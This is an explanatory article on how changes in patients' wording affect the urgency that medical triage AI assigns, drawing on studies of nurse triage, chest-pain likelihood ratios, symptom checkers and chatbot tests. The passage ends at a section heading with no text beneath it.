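# How patients' wording changes the urgency that medical triage AI assigns

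## What a triage model decides and what counts as the same complaint in other words

Triage sorts patients by how soon they need care and where they should get it. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) credits its moral principle to Dominique-Jean Larrey, a French army surgeon of the Revolutionary and Napoleonic wars, who held that the most dangerously wounded should come first, "without regard to rank or distinction".

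A nurse usually sorts patients, at the front desk of an emergency department or on a telephone line, but software does a growing share of this work. Symptom checkers present fixed questions to the user and return advice. Basu also finds urgency-estimating software in emergency departments, on nurse lines, in patient portals (the websites where patients write to their doctors) and in chatbots. Some of this software runs on large language models, programs that generate text in response to the text they receive. These models work mainly from words, and two people with the same illness rarely describe it in the same words.

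### Urgency levels and the two errors

A triage scale is a short ordered list of categories, and its form depends on where the patient is. In an emergency department the patient has already arrived, so the scale ranks who goes first. Over 70% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. The nurse takes the first vital signs into account and judges how dangerous the situation looks and how many resources, such as blood tests or scans, the visit will take (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*).

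Telephone triage levels mostly describe where callers should get care, because callers are still at home. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) describe how the nurse picks the written guideline for the caller's complaint and asks its questions from most to least urgent. The first "yes" determines the advice. The top level is an ambulance, the next is going to the emergency department now, and the bottom is care at home. For written messages, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, use four levels: self-care (no clinical response needed), schedule-visit (days to weeks), urgent-clinician-review (24 to 48 hours) and emergency-referral (immediately).

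Undertriage means assigning a lower urgency than the case requires, and overtriage means assigning a higher one. Overtriage leads to unnecessary tests and bills for the patient and longer waits for everyone else in the queue. Undertriage delays care for the sick person, and Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) measured these delays in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*. Among patients with an aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery), doctors ordered the chest scan after about 46 minutes for undertriaged patients and 37 minutes for correctly triaged ones. They ordered a drug to slow the heart after 48 and 31 minutes, respectively. For bleeding around the brain, undertriage was associated with a 33-minute delay in ordering blood pressure drugs but only a 2.4-minute delay in ordering the head scan, which the researchers acknowledge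 may not matter clinically.

In one common type of heart attack the difference was under a minute. Nurses in those hospitals follow a protocol for a rapid electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity), which probably made up for the wrong triage level. So the harm from undertriage depends a good deal on what safeguards follow the triage decision, and a person told by a chatbot to stay home has no such protocol to catch the error.

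### One message through a language-model triage tool

Zhou and Li publish the full prompt that the model receives, so readers can follow a message all the way through. Suppose a patient sends "My surgical wound is getting redder and there's some pus", which their labelling guideline gives as a clear case of urgent-clinician-review.

The tool places the message at the end of a fixed page of instructions, which assigns the model the role of a triage classifier and defines the four levels. The definition of urgent-clinician-review includes "signs of infection", so a message that mentions redness and pus should get that level. For close calls, the instructions tell the model to go by the most severe signal, choose the higher-risk of two adjacent levels when in doubt, and lower the threshold for infants, pregnant women, the elderly and people with weak immune systems. In some runs, Zhou and Li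 also add four or twelve labeled example messages.

The model then generates a short answer in JSON, a format that other programs can read, with fields for the level, the model's confidence and whether information is missing. A program extracts the level from this answer. It can't do so when the answer contains none of the four permitted levels, which happened in at most 2.7% of cases in any language-model setting.

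The patient controls the wording of the complaint but not the rest of the prompt, which also affects how well the model performs. Across the six small models in the study, all released between 2023 and 2025, adding twelve examples to the prompt raised the average score from 0.351 to 0.406, where 1 is perfect. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 0.475. A finding about wording may therefore not hold for the same model under other instructions.

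In the system that Janiszewski and colleagues built, GPT-5.2 answers each guideline question yes or no from a nurse's note, and a fixed rule, rather than the model, turns the first "yes" into an urgency level. Emergency department models get more than words. *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) used records that contain heart rate, temperature and other vital signs, a pain score and the chief complaint, the short statement of why the patient came. The patient's wording doesn't change a measured heart rate. A chatbot often has only the patient's message, so wording can matter most there.

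Researchers score these tools by comparing the assigned level with a reference label, the level they treat as correct. Lee and colleagues warn that these labels differ in quality. One of their datasets keeps the nurse's first decision, including mistakes. In a second, three experts relabelled the cases in hindsight, and a third consists of textbook cases with unambiguous answers. With the same plain prompt, models of the GPT-4o generation matched 79% of the textbook labels and 52% of the experts' labels.

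### Why identical text can receive different answers

A triage model can give different answers to the same wording, and researchers need to know how often this happens before they can attribute a changed answer to a change in wording. This run-to-run variation has two main sources.

One is deliberate. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every word fragment that could come next, and the software draws one at random with probability

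$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is a setting called temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring fragment. Suppose that, at the point where the level appears, "urgent" has probability 0.6 and "schedule" 0.4. Two runs on the same message will then disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. At temperature 0 the software takes the top fragment every time.

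The other source of variation remains even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced it mainly to server load, in a post that software developer Willison (2025) quotes on his blog. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives a slightly different total. This usually doesn't affect the model's answer, but it can when two urgency levels are almost tied.

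How much a model's answers vary between runs depends on the model and its settings. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small open models, both far from the frontier, five times on the same hospital record tasks. Among the tasks in which Llama-3.1-8B ordered any tests or drugs, its orders differed between runs in 11 of 21 at a temperature of 0.05 and in all 43 at 0.7. More directly on triage, Janiszewski and colleagues repeated runs on telephone triage notes and concluded that the errors GPT-5.2 made without the nurses' guidelines were systematic, not sampling noise. Repeating a run and taking the most common answer would do little to correct such errors.

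### Paraphrase, framing and changed facts

A patient might write, "The pain is low down on the right side of my belly. It started last night and I've thrown up twice." The wording could have differed in three ways, which need to be considered separately.

- Paraphrase keeps every clinically relevant fact. Invented example: "Since last night my lower right belly has been hurting, and I've vomited two times."
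- Framing leaves the symptoms alone and changes the tone or adds a remark. Invented example: the original message, followed by "My husband says I'm making a fuss."
- Changed facts add, drop or blur something clinical. Invented example: "My stomach's been off since last night and I've been sick." The location has gone, "off" may or may not mean pain, and "sick" could mean vomiting or just nausea.

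The right urgency level depends on the clinical facts. If two messages contain the same facts, one level is right for both, so a model that assigns two different levels has made at least one mistake. It isn't necessary to know which level is correct to see this. That is the sense in which paraphrase and framing can expose brittleness, meaning that the output depends on something that should make no difference. (The argument is weaker for neighbouring levels, since clinicians may find both defensible. Zhou and Li's own annotators often disagreed over where self-care ends and a routine visit begins.)

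None of this applies when the facts change. "My stomach's been off" is a vaguer message, so a lower urgency level might be fair, and the best response might be to ask where it hurts. The system of Janiszewski and colleagues, for example, counts anything the note doesn't mention as absent, so it would answer "no" to a guideline question about pain on one side if the note left that out. The missing detail may put the patient in danger, which is a serious problem with the service but a different one from brittleness.

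People disagree about where framing or paraphrase stops and a new fact starts. Adjectives cause much of this disagreement. Zhou and Li's instructions reserve emergency-referral for chest pain that is "severe or crushing" or comes with another warning sign, while their guideline assigns chest pain of unclear severity to urgent-clinician-review. A patient who says "tight" instead of "crushing" may think she has said the same thing, but under those rules she has removed a criterion for emergency-referral.

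It is also hard to decide whether a change in tone changes the complaint. Triage nurses pay attention to distress, and Sax and colleagues name distress, confusion and pain among the important measures of urgency that hospital records capture badly. A calm message and a frightened one about the same symptoms may therefore deserve different urgency levels. A relative's remark can be an opinion about the patient, such as "My husband says I'm making a fuss", or evidence about the cause, such as "My husband ate the same meal and he's ill as well".

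One way to settle such cases is to ask clinicians. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) gives messages with altered gender and tone to practising physicians and language models, and compares their recommendations on managing at home, an in-person visit and the use of medical resources. If the alterations change the model's recommendations but not the physicians', that is strong evidence that the model is brittle. If both change, the altered words may have carried relevant information, or the physicians and the model may share a prejudice.

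### Flips, flip rate and direction

A flip is a change in the assigned urgency level between two versions of the same case. Here is the belly pain case again, with answers from an imaginary tool that uses Zhou and Li's four levels.

| Version (all invented) | Level assigned | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original: pain low on the right since last night, vomited twice | emergency-referral | – |
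| Paraphrase of the same facts | emergency-referral | none |
| Original plus "My husband says I'm making a fuss" | schedule-visit | two levels down |

The husband's remark produced a flip, but the paraphrase did not. The flip rate is the share of cases with at least one flip across the versions compared, so this case counts once no matter how many of its versions disagree. If 10 of 40 cases contain a flip, the flip rate is 25%.

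Upward and downward changes need to be reported separately, because a tool that moves ten cases up a level and ten down has the same average urgency as before, which hides all twenty changes. Identifying the error also requires the physicians' label. If physicians labelled the belly pain case emergency-referral, the remark caused undertriage by two levels, which Zhou and Li class as severe. If they labelled it schedule-visit, the original answer was overtriage and the remark happened to correct it. A tool with a flip rate of zero can still be inaccurate, because it can give the same wrong level every time.

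The chance of seeing at least one disagreement also rises with the number of runs, even when the tool is equally stable. Suppose a tool gives its usual level to an unchanged message 90% of the time and one other level 10% of the time. The chance of at least one disagreement among $k$ runs is $1 - 0.9^k - 0.1^k$, which is 18% for two runs, 41% for five and 65% for ten. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which in this example stays at 18% for any number of runs. Similarly, a study that tries ten wordings of each message will find flips in more messages than one that tries two. A fair test compares the flip rate across wordings with the flip rate for repeated identical text over the same number of runs.

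### How often triage nurses get it wrong

Nurses are the natural comparison, and they make many errors. In the largest audit, from the US health care organisation Kaiser Permanente, Sax and colleagues examined 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. All were triaged with version 4 of the ESI. They estimated that nurses assigned the wrong level in 32.2% of visits, with overtriage in 28.9% and undertriage in 3.3% (176,131 visits).

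The audit compared each patient's assigned level with the care that followed. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses agreed on a list of critical treatments and on rules for each level. A patient at level 3, for instance, counted as undertriaged if they then received a life-saving or similarly critical treatment, and as overtriaged if the visit used fewer than two types of resource. The triage nurses had given level 1 or 2 to 65.9% of the patients who turned out to need critical treatment. Only about a third of the undertriage was "meaningful" in the study's terms, so the wrong level may have mattered little for the rest.

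The risk of error varied by patient and hospital. After adjustment for vital signs, other illnesses and other factors, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of undertriage than White patients, and Black men had a 41% higher risk than White women. Patients taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug had a 30% higher risk than those who did not. The rate of undertriage varied threefold between hospitals. Patients whose first language was not English had a slightly lower risk, by about 5%, although one would expect a higher risk if trouble with words were the main cause of error. Results appeared worse in a companion study of more than a million children's visits in the same system, where nurses triaged only 34.1% correctly and undertriaged 7.4%, according to MDedge, a medical news outlet.

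The audit holds nurses to a harsh standard because it relies on information that nobody has at the front desk. A patient who looked stable and then collapsed can count as a nurse's mistake. Nurses score much higher on written cases with a settled answer. On the 50 scenarios of Janiszewski and colleagues, five expert telephone nurses chose the reference level 94.4% of the time. A model's score on written cases should be compared with that figure, since a comparison with the audit's 32.2% error rate would make the model look better than it should. The audit also covers only adults, and version 5 of the ESI has since replaced the version it examined.

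The audit has a larger gap on wording, because it has no second version of any patient's complaint. It compares the nurse's level with the patient's later treatment, which gives an error rate for human triage. Even with five million visits, it cannot give a flip rate, which is how often a nurse would have chosen another level if the same patient had used other words.

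## Chest pain: what patients say and how urgency follows from it

Whether a changed word should change the urgency level depends on what a clinician can infer from it about the illness. Researchers have studied this closely for chest pain by comparing what tens of thousands of patients reported with their eventual diagnoses.

Triage staff most want to catch acute coronary syndrome (ACS), a heart attack or unstable angina, in which blood flow to the heart suddenly falls. About 10% of patients with acute chest pain have it, according to *Does This Patient With Chest Pain Have Acute Coronary Syndrome?* (2015), a review in JAMA. Many of the others have something harmless, such as a strained muscle, though a few have a different emergency, such as a blood clot in the lung. Unnecessary admissions waste money, and missed heart attacks put patients at risk. *Utility of the History and Physical Examination*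 (Dezman, Mattu and Body, 2017) puts the US bill for admitting patients with chest pain at $11.5 billion in 2011, and reports that patients with a missed heart attack die at least twice as often as similar patients whose doctors recognise it.

### The words patients use

The textbook description of angina dates from 1768, when the physician William Heberden wrote of a painful, strangling sensation in the breast, with anxiety and sometimes pain in the left arm, that came with exertion and went away with rest (Swap and Nagurney, 2005, *Value and Limitations of Chest Pain History in the Evaluation of Patients*). The *SIRM/SIC consensus document on the management of patients with acute chest pain*, by two Italian medical societies, has a slightly wider list of descriptions that should make a doctor think of acute coronary syndrome (ACS): pressure, tightness, heaviness and burning.

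Many patients with acute coronary syndrome (ACS) do not report oppressive pain. *Diagnostic accuracy of signs and symptoms in acute coronary syndrome* (Raat, Nees and Vaes, 2024) pooled 24 studies with 72,992 patients from emergency departments, general practices, ambulance services and telephone lines. Among patients with ACS, 68% reported oppressive pain, a category that included heaviness and tightness when a study did not separate them from pain.

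Pain from the esophagus and pain from the heart can both be felt behind the breastbone, so "indigestion" is hard to interpret, even though a patient who uses the word seems to be pointing away from the heart. In a study of 531 emergency patients that Dezman and colleagues tabulate, 15.8% of those with acute coronary syndrome (ACS) reported indigestion, as did 15.5% of those without it, so the word did not help to identify ACS or rule it out.

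Some patients deny having pain. According to *How to Approach Patients with Acute Chest Pain*, a guide for clinicians, patients commonly speak of discomfort or breathlessness instead. In the same study of 531 patients, only 70% of those with ACS had chest pain among their symptoms. Someone who writes "it isn't pain, just a tightness" has reported the important symptom, but a program that looks for the word "pain" could miss it. A nurse or model that files a complaint under "indigestion" may never ask the chest pain questions.

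Clinicians avoid some of these problems by asking questions. Swap and Nagurney suggest starting with the patient's own adjectives, then asking the patient to trace with a finger where the pain goes. If a patient says the pain lasts "seconds", they suggest that the doctor tap out four seconds to confirm that the patient means this, a check that someone typing into a chatbot doesn't get.

### How much diagnostic weight a word carries

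A likelihood ratio measures the weight of a word. It compares how often patients with the illness use the word with how often patients without the illness use it:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{word} \mid \text{illness})}{P(\text{word} \mid \text{no illness})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the word is uninformative. If the ratio is above 1, the illness is more likely when a patient uses the word, and if it is below 1, the illness is less likely. In the pooled studies, 68% of patients with ACS reported oppressive pain, but so did 54% of those without ACS, and Raat and colleagues estimate the ratio at only 1.28.

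Swap and Nagurney collected ratios for heart attacks alone, leaving out unstable angina.

| What the patient reports | Likelihood ratio for a heart attack (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Pain spreads to the right arm or shoulder | 4.7 (1.9–12) |
| Pain spreads to both arms or shoulders | 4.1 (2.5–6.5) |
| Exertion brings it on | 2.4 (1.5–3.8) |
| Pain spreads to the left arm | 2.3 (1.7–3.1) |
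| Sweating | 2.0 (1.9–2.2) |
| "Pressure" | 1.3 (1.2–1.5) |
| "Sharp" | 0.3 (0.2–0.5) |
| Changes with body position | 0.3 (0.2–0.5) |
| Worse on a deep breath or cough | 0.2 (0.1–0.3) |

Where the pain spreads and what brings it on can matter more than the classic adjective. Describing the pain as "sharp" lowers the odds of a heart attack by about 70%, while "pressure" raises them by only about 30%.

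Severity is a weak clue to ACS. The studies that Swap and Nagurney reviewed found no significant difference in pain severity between ACS and other causes, though a meta-analysis that Dezman and colleagues describe found a ratio of 1.68 for severe pain. These findings give little support to the "severe or crushing" rule in Zhou and Li's instructions. Severity matters more for a torn aorta, since 91% of patients with one describe the pain as severe or the worst they have ever had.

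Bayes' rule combines a likelihood ratio with the risk before the patient has described the pain:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times LR$$

If a patient with a 10% starting risk of ACS says the pain is sharp, updating that risk requires a likelihood ratio for ACS rather than for heart attacks alone. Dezman and colleagues list this ratio as 0.5.

- Odds before: 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111
- Odds after: 0.111 × 0.5 = 0.056
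- Risk after: 0.056 / 1.056 = 5.3%

For a patient who reports pressure, the same calculation with 1.28 gives a risk of 12.5%. Dezman and colleagues say many clinicians would accept a risk of at most 1%, so both patients need urgent assessment with an electrocardiogram and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases.

A lower ratio for "sharp" wouldn't change this. With Swap and Nagurney's ratio of 0.3 for heart attacks, the remaining risk is 3.2%. Lowering the risk from 10% to 1% would take a ratio of about 0.09, and no ratio in the table is that low. Multiplying the ratios for "sharp" (0.3) and "worse on a deep breath" (0.2) would bring the risk down to 0.7%, but only if the two clues are independent. Sharp pain is often worse on a deep breath, so the product may count one clue twice. Swap and Nagurney concluded that no element of the history, alone or in combination,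 identifies patients whom doctors can safely discharge without further tests.

Dezman and colleagues work through a realistic case of a 50-year-old man with central chest pain "like indigestion" after a large meal. They start from a risk of 16% and apply the likelihood ratios for central pain (1.3), indigestion (1.0) and sudden onset (1.1). They report the result as a probability of 0.27, but this is the odds, which correspond to a probability of about 21%. A normal electrocardiogram lowers the probability to about 5%, which is still too high to send him home.

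Replacing "pressure" with "sharp" changes a clinical fact, so it is not a paraphrase. The evidence supports lowering a model's estimate of ACS from about 12% to about 5%, and the model might reasonably place the patient who says "sharp" behind the one who says "pressure" in a queue. But the word "sharp" is far too weak as evidence to justify recommending care at home.

### Why "atypical" is a poor label

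Doctors used to call chest pain "typical" if it resembled Heberden's description and "atypical" if it didn't. In the 2021 US chest pain guideline, the American Heart Association and other societies prefer "cardiac", "possibly cardiac" and "non-cardiac", according to the SIRM/SIC document.

Swap and Nagurney found that clinicians and researchers who used the older label, "atypical", often failed to define it or disagreed about what it meant. How typical the pain seemed also did little to predict ACS. Dezman and colleagues describe a study in which emergency doctors rated the typicality of pain in 912 patients whose electrocardiograms had not settled the diagnosis. The ratings had an area under the curve of 0.54 to 0.55, and experienced doctors did no better than novices. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with ACS gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen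 patient without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

"Atypical" is also easy to take as "probably not the heart". The patient with sharp pain and a 5% risk of ACS would have counted as atypical, but "possibly cardiac" describes her better because it makes clear that she still needs tests. If a triage model is instructed to treat atypical pain as less urgent, it will rely on a distinction that doctors could not use reliably.

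### Differences by sex, age and culture

Manten, Hummel and colleagues (2025), in *Sex differences in chest pain presentation, triage assessment, and outcomes*, describe mixed evidence for the common belief that women having a heart attack usually lack the classic symptoms. In some hospital studies, women with acute coronary syndrome (ACS) reported chest pain less often than men and more often reported back pain, nausea or loss of appetite. Studies that recorded symptoms systematically found more similarities than differences. *Focused Chest Pain Assessment for Early Detection of Acute Coronary Syndrome* also found more similarities, with pain behind the breastbone and pain on exertion pointing to ACS in both sexes.

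Manten and colleagues speculate that biases in how patients report symptoms and in which patients researchers study may explain the conflict. If reporting is the cause, women and men might differ more in a free-text message, where they choose what to mention, than in answers to a nurse's fixed questions. The difference would then affect chatbots more than telephone lines.

Age may matter too. In the study of 531 emergency patients, chest pain and pain spreading to the arm pointed to ACS in patients under 70. In older patients, neither symptom did, and having more of the typical symptoms made no difference.

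The evidence on culture is harder to interpret. Dezman and colleagues report an analysis of 1,868 patients at 12 emergency departments across the Asia-Pacific region. Between 64% and 66% of Chinese, Indian and Korean patients reported "typical" symptoms, compared with 23% of white patients. Yet typical symptoms predicted ACS only among the 100 Indian patients, and that estimate was very uncertain. Among Chinese patients, pain on exertion made ACS less likely, the reverse of the pattern in Swap and Nagurney's table. The researchers who did the analysis still thought the differences didn't matter much in practice, because symptoms had so little diagnostic value in any group.

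The meaning of these adjectives may also vary between cultures. Swap and Nagurney give "sharp" as an example and advise using an interpreter where necessary. If a patient says "sharp" to mean severe rather than stabbing, a model that applies the likelihood ratio of 0.3 would lower its risk estimate without justification. Because likelihood ratios from English-speaking hospitals can't correct for this, the model might need to ask a follow-up question about what the patient means.

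### The TRACE study of telephone triage

Manten and colleagues' own data come from TRACE, a study of patients who contacted an out-of-hours primary care centre in Alkmaar, the Netherlands, in 2017 about chest pain. The centre serves about 240,000 people. The researchers included 1,802 adults, with a median age of 54, and got their diagnoses from their family doctors' records.

A triage assistant first checked consciousness and breathing, then asked seven questions about the pain's type, duration, severity, course, location and spread, and any accompanying symptoms. A computer program turned the answers into an urgency level from U1 (an ambulance immediately) to U5 (advice only). The assistant could change this level after consulting a doctor. The protocol took no account of the patient's sex.

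| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,038 | 764 |
| Assistant altered the program's urgency level | 16.4% | 12.9% |
| Final level U1 or U2 (care within an hour) | 60.4% | 57.0% |
| ACS, among patients with follow-up | 46 (5.4%) | 53 (8.5%) |
| Patients with ACS who received U1 | 33 of 46 (72%) | 34 of 53 (64%) |
| Patients with ACS who got an ambulance | 82.6% | 66.0% |

Most symptoms were similar in women and men. Women were somewhat more likely to have pain behind the breastbone or pain that spread, while men were more likely to report mild or left-sided pain. An ambulance went to just under a third of the women and just over a third of the men, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

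Women therefore got about the same urgency as men, although fewer of them had ACS. Manten and colleagues interpret this as somewhat excessive caution. The data don't suggest that triage missed women with ACS more often than men with ACS. The figures suggest it may have missed them less often, though with 99 cases the gap in ambulance use could be chance. An Australian study that Manten and colleagues discuss, however, found worse care for women, who faced more delays and were less likely to get the treatment that guidelines recommend. Much of that care took place in hospital, after the stage that TRACE examined.

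Errors were common for both sexes. About a third of the patients with ACS (32 of 99) did not get the top urgency level, though some will have got the next one down. About 29% of patients without ACS were given the top level. Even a fixed protocol with seven questions sorts chest pain poorly, so a language model is unlikely to do it well from the wording of a single message.

TRACE's data limit what it can show about wording. The researchers had outcomes for only 1,470 patients, and doctors could have missed ACS in people they didn't send to hospital. The study does not include people who rang for an ambulance directly. It also lacks people who gave indigestion or breathlessness, rather than chest pain, as their main complaint, the patients whose wording might have misled the assistant. The analysis uses coded answers to the seven questions, so it can't show whether "tight" and "heavy" led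 to different urgency levels.

### ChatGPT-4 on identical chest pain cases

Heston and Lewis (2024), in *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, tested the September 2023 version of ChatGPT-4, which newer models have since superseded. They generated three files of 10,000 simulated patients each and uploaded each file five times, each time in a new session. In each session, they asked the model for every patient's risk score and the weight it gave to each item of information.

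Two of the files contained the inputs to TIMI and HEART, standard scores that doctors use to predict heart attacks and deaths in patients with chest pain. On average, ChatGPT-4 tracked both closely, with correlations of 0.898 for TIMI and 0.928 for HEART. For individual patients, it differed from TIMI in 45% of cases and from HEART in 48%. Some of these differences were dangerous. ChatGPT-4 placed 2,405 patients in the low-risk group, but HEART put 581 (24%) of them at moderate or high risk.

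Those percentages measure disagreement with the scoring tools. The third file better measures disagreement between sessions. It is also closer to triage, because it contained 44 facts from the history and physical examination and no test results. At least three of the five sessions agreed on the broad diagnostic category, such as cardiovascular or gastrointestinal, in only 56% of cases. At least four agreed in 22%, and all five in 5%. Among patients with an average risk score of 4 out of 10, scores from individual sessions ranged from 2 to 9.

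Vocabulary did not cause this run-to-run variation, because every session received the same rows of numbers and yes/no codes. The weights also suggest that in each session the model in effect devised one scoring formula and applied it to the whole file. If so, the study compares five formulas rather than 50,000 separate judgements, and a chatbot that answers one patient at a time might be more or less consistent.

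The formulas give a hint about the effect of wording, because "heavy" and "burning" pain were among the 44 items. All five formulas raised the risk for heavy pain and lowered it for burning pain, with average weights of +0.050 and −0.028. Changing a patient's pain from heavy to burning therefore lowered the score by 0.078 on average, almost as much as the average weight of age, which was the largest at 0.080. Yet the SIRM/SIC document lists burning alongside heaviness as a reason to suspect ACS. If the model treats free text as the formulas treat these items, a patient who writes "burning" would get a lower risk score than the Italian societies' view of her symptoms would suggest.

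### Changing the patient's sex in symptom checkers

Khan and Paasche-Orlow (2026), in *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, tested three public services, Ada Health, Isabel Healthcare and Docus AI, on 25 and 26 March 2026. They entered each case for a man and a woman in their forties, changing only the sex. One acute coronary syndrome (ACS) vignette described chest pressure spreading down the left arm, nausea and shortness of breath. The other described fatigue, jaw ache, upper back pain, nausea and shortness of breath, with no chest pain.

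| | With chest pressure: man / woman | Without chest pain: man / woman |
|---|---|---|
| Isabel: rank of heart attack | 1st / 3rd | 3rd / 1st |
| Docus: probability of ACS | high / high | high / moderate |
| Ada: probability of heart attack | 5 in 10 / 4 in 10 | 6 in 100 / 3 in 100 |

Isabel ranked a heart attack lower for the woman than for the man in the first vignette and higher in the second. Of the three tools, only Docus worded its advice on ACS less urgently for one sex. In the case without chest pain, it called immediate medical attention "crucial" for the man and prompt evaluation "important" for the woman. It explained its estimate for the man by saying that such symptoms occur "especially in males", and its estimate for the woman by saying that ACS can present atypically "especially in women". Ada gave both patients the same top diagnosis, hyperventilation, and the same urgency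 label. Isabel gives no separate urgency advice.

This is weak evidence of bias. Khan and Paasche-Orlow ran each case once, always with the man first, so they can't separate an effect of sex from run-to-run variation. They describe their findings as a source of hypotheses. Sex is also a clinical fact rather than a choice of words. In TRACE, ACS was more common among the men, so it may be correct to assign somewhat different probabilities of ACS to a man and a woman who are otherwise identical.

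A difference in urgency between men and women is harder to defend. Khan and Paasche-Orlow argue that the threshold for urgent care should depend on a person's absolute risk, not on whether the other sex's risk is higher. Ada's lowest estimate, 3% for the woman without chest pain, is still above the 1% risk that many clinicians would accept.

The table also shows that Ada's estimate for the man fell from 5 in 10 to 6 in 100 when the symptoms changed from chest pressure to jaw ache and fatigue. This was far more than the estimate changed with sex, though the researchers were not testing for it. Some fall is reasonable, since the second vignette also leaves out the arm pain. But Raat and colleagues' figures suggest that the absence of oppressive pain lowers the odds of ACS by only about 30%. If a patient feels pressure but doesn't mention it, Ada's estimate could fall by much more than that.

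*Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* accounts better for chance. The researchers swapped the patient's gender in 50 hospital notes and sent GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 10,000 prompts, an average of 100 for each version of a note. Diagnostic accuracy differed significantly between the two versions in 11 cases (22%) and was lower for women in conditions such as coronary artery disease. This is firmer evidence that gender changed the output, but the model was giving diagnoses, not urgency levels.

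### Other tests of language models on chest pain

Instructions can make a model err toward too much care or too little. In *Policy-Anchored Evaluation of Large Language Model Disposition Recommendations for ED Chest Pain*, a 2026 preprint that has not passed peer review, Lutz, Teigman and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 where to send 31 chest pain patients at one hospital, with options from discharge to intensive care. Without further instructions, it chose too high a level of care in 22 cases and too low in 3. It recommended a heart monitor or intensive care for 77% of the patients, compared with 26% for the reference physician.

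The researchers then gave other configurations the 2021 guideline and the hospital's own policy. Agreement with the physician improved, but one configuration's errors became mostly undertriage, with 14 cases rated too low and 6 too high. OpenEvidence, a separate tool that draws on medical literature, showed the same tendency. Much of this undertriage came from recommendations for an observation pathway that the hospital didn't have. Two emergency physicians agreed on 30 of the 31 cases, and no configuration came close to that level of agreement. With so few cases, the exact counts mean little, but the reversal matters for studies of wording because the same change in wording could cause undertriage under one set of instructions and be hidden by general overcaution under another.

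Test results help a model assess chest pain more than a well-chosen adjective could. *Potential and limitations of large language models in acute chest pain triage* (2026), a letter in the *Emergency Care Journal*, summarises a study of ChatGPT 4.0 on 178 emergency patients. The model's area under the curve for predicting serious cardiac events was 0.699 with the history and an electrocardiogram, and rose to 0.776 when the researchers added two troponin tests.

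### What a rewording test would have to hold fixed

None of these studies reworded a chest pain complaint while keeping its facts fixed. Heston and Lewis repeated identical data, Khan and Paasche-Orlow changed the patient's sex, and Lutz and colleagues changed the model's instructions. Their results therefore can't be used to estimate how often paraphrasing a chest pain complaint changes the urgency assigned to it.

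The likelihood ratios help to show which pairs of messages would make a fair test. "There's a pressure in my chest" and "it feels like something is pressing on my chest" are paraphrases, so they would make a fair pair, but "pressure" and "sharp" would not. "Pressure" and "burning" are a doubtful pair, because the Italian societies treat both as signs of ACS, while a doctor may take "burning" to mean acid reflux.

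A patient who writes "it feels like indigestion" is describing a symptom, while one who describes pressure and adds "it's probably just indigestion" is offering a diagnosis. The diagnosis is framing, so it should not change the urgency level. The symptom is a clinical fact, but its likelihood ratio is 1.0, so it is no reason to lower the level either.

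## Two similar headache messages that received opposite advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) collected hundreds of descriptions of illness in people's own words for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study at the University of Oxford. Two of them, both describing a subarachnoid hemorrhage (a stroke caused by bleeding around the brain), became a widely reported example of a chatbot's advice changing with the user's wording. GPT-4o advised one writer to rest in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. None of the chest pain studies compared two people's own descriptions of the same illness.

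### The Oxford experiment

Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different language model: GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant worked through at most two of ten written scenarios, and each group contributed 600 responses.

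The scenarios ranged from a common cold to the hemorrhage. Each described the patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, including many irrelevant details, so participants had to decide what to pass on. They then chose one of five urgency levels (self-care, a routine appointment with a family doctor, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance) and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had revised each scenario until they agreed on the correct level. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answer, listed the relevant conditions.

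Bean and colleagues also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases but chose the correct urgency level in only 56.3%, with GPT-4o at 64.7%, Command R+ at 55.5% and Llama 3 at 48.8%. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, Danielle Bitterman, who studies patients' use of AI at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, suggested a reason for the urgency errors. She said models are trained mainly on textbooks and case reports and get little exposure to the free-form decision-making that doctors learn through experience.

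Participants who used the models did worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the correct level in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the correct level about as often, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. All four groups tended to undertriage.

The patient's wording can explain only part of this drop. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. This is well below 94.9%, so something went wrong before or while the model answered. But it is also about twice as often as participants named a relevant condition in their final answers, so many people received a correct suggestion and didn't use it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the conditions participants chose were correct only slightly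 more often.

### The headache messages phrase by phrase

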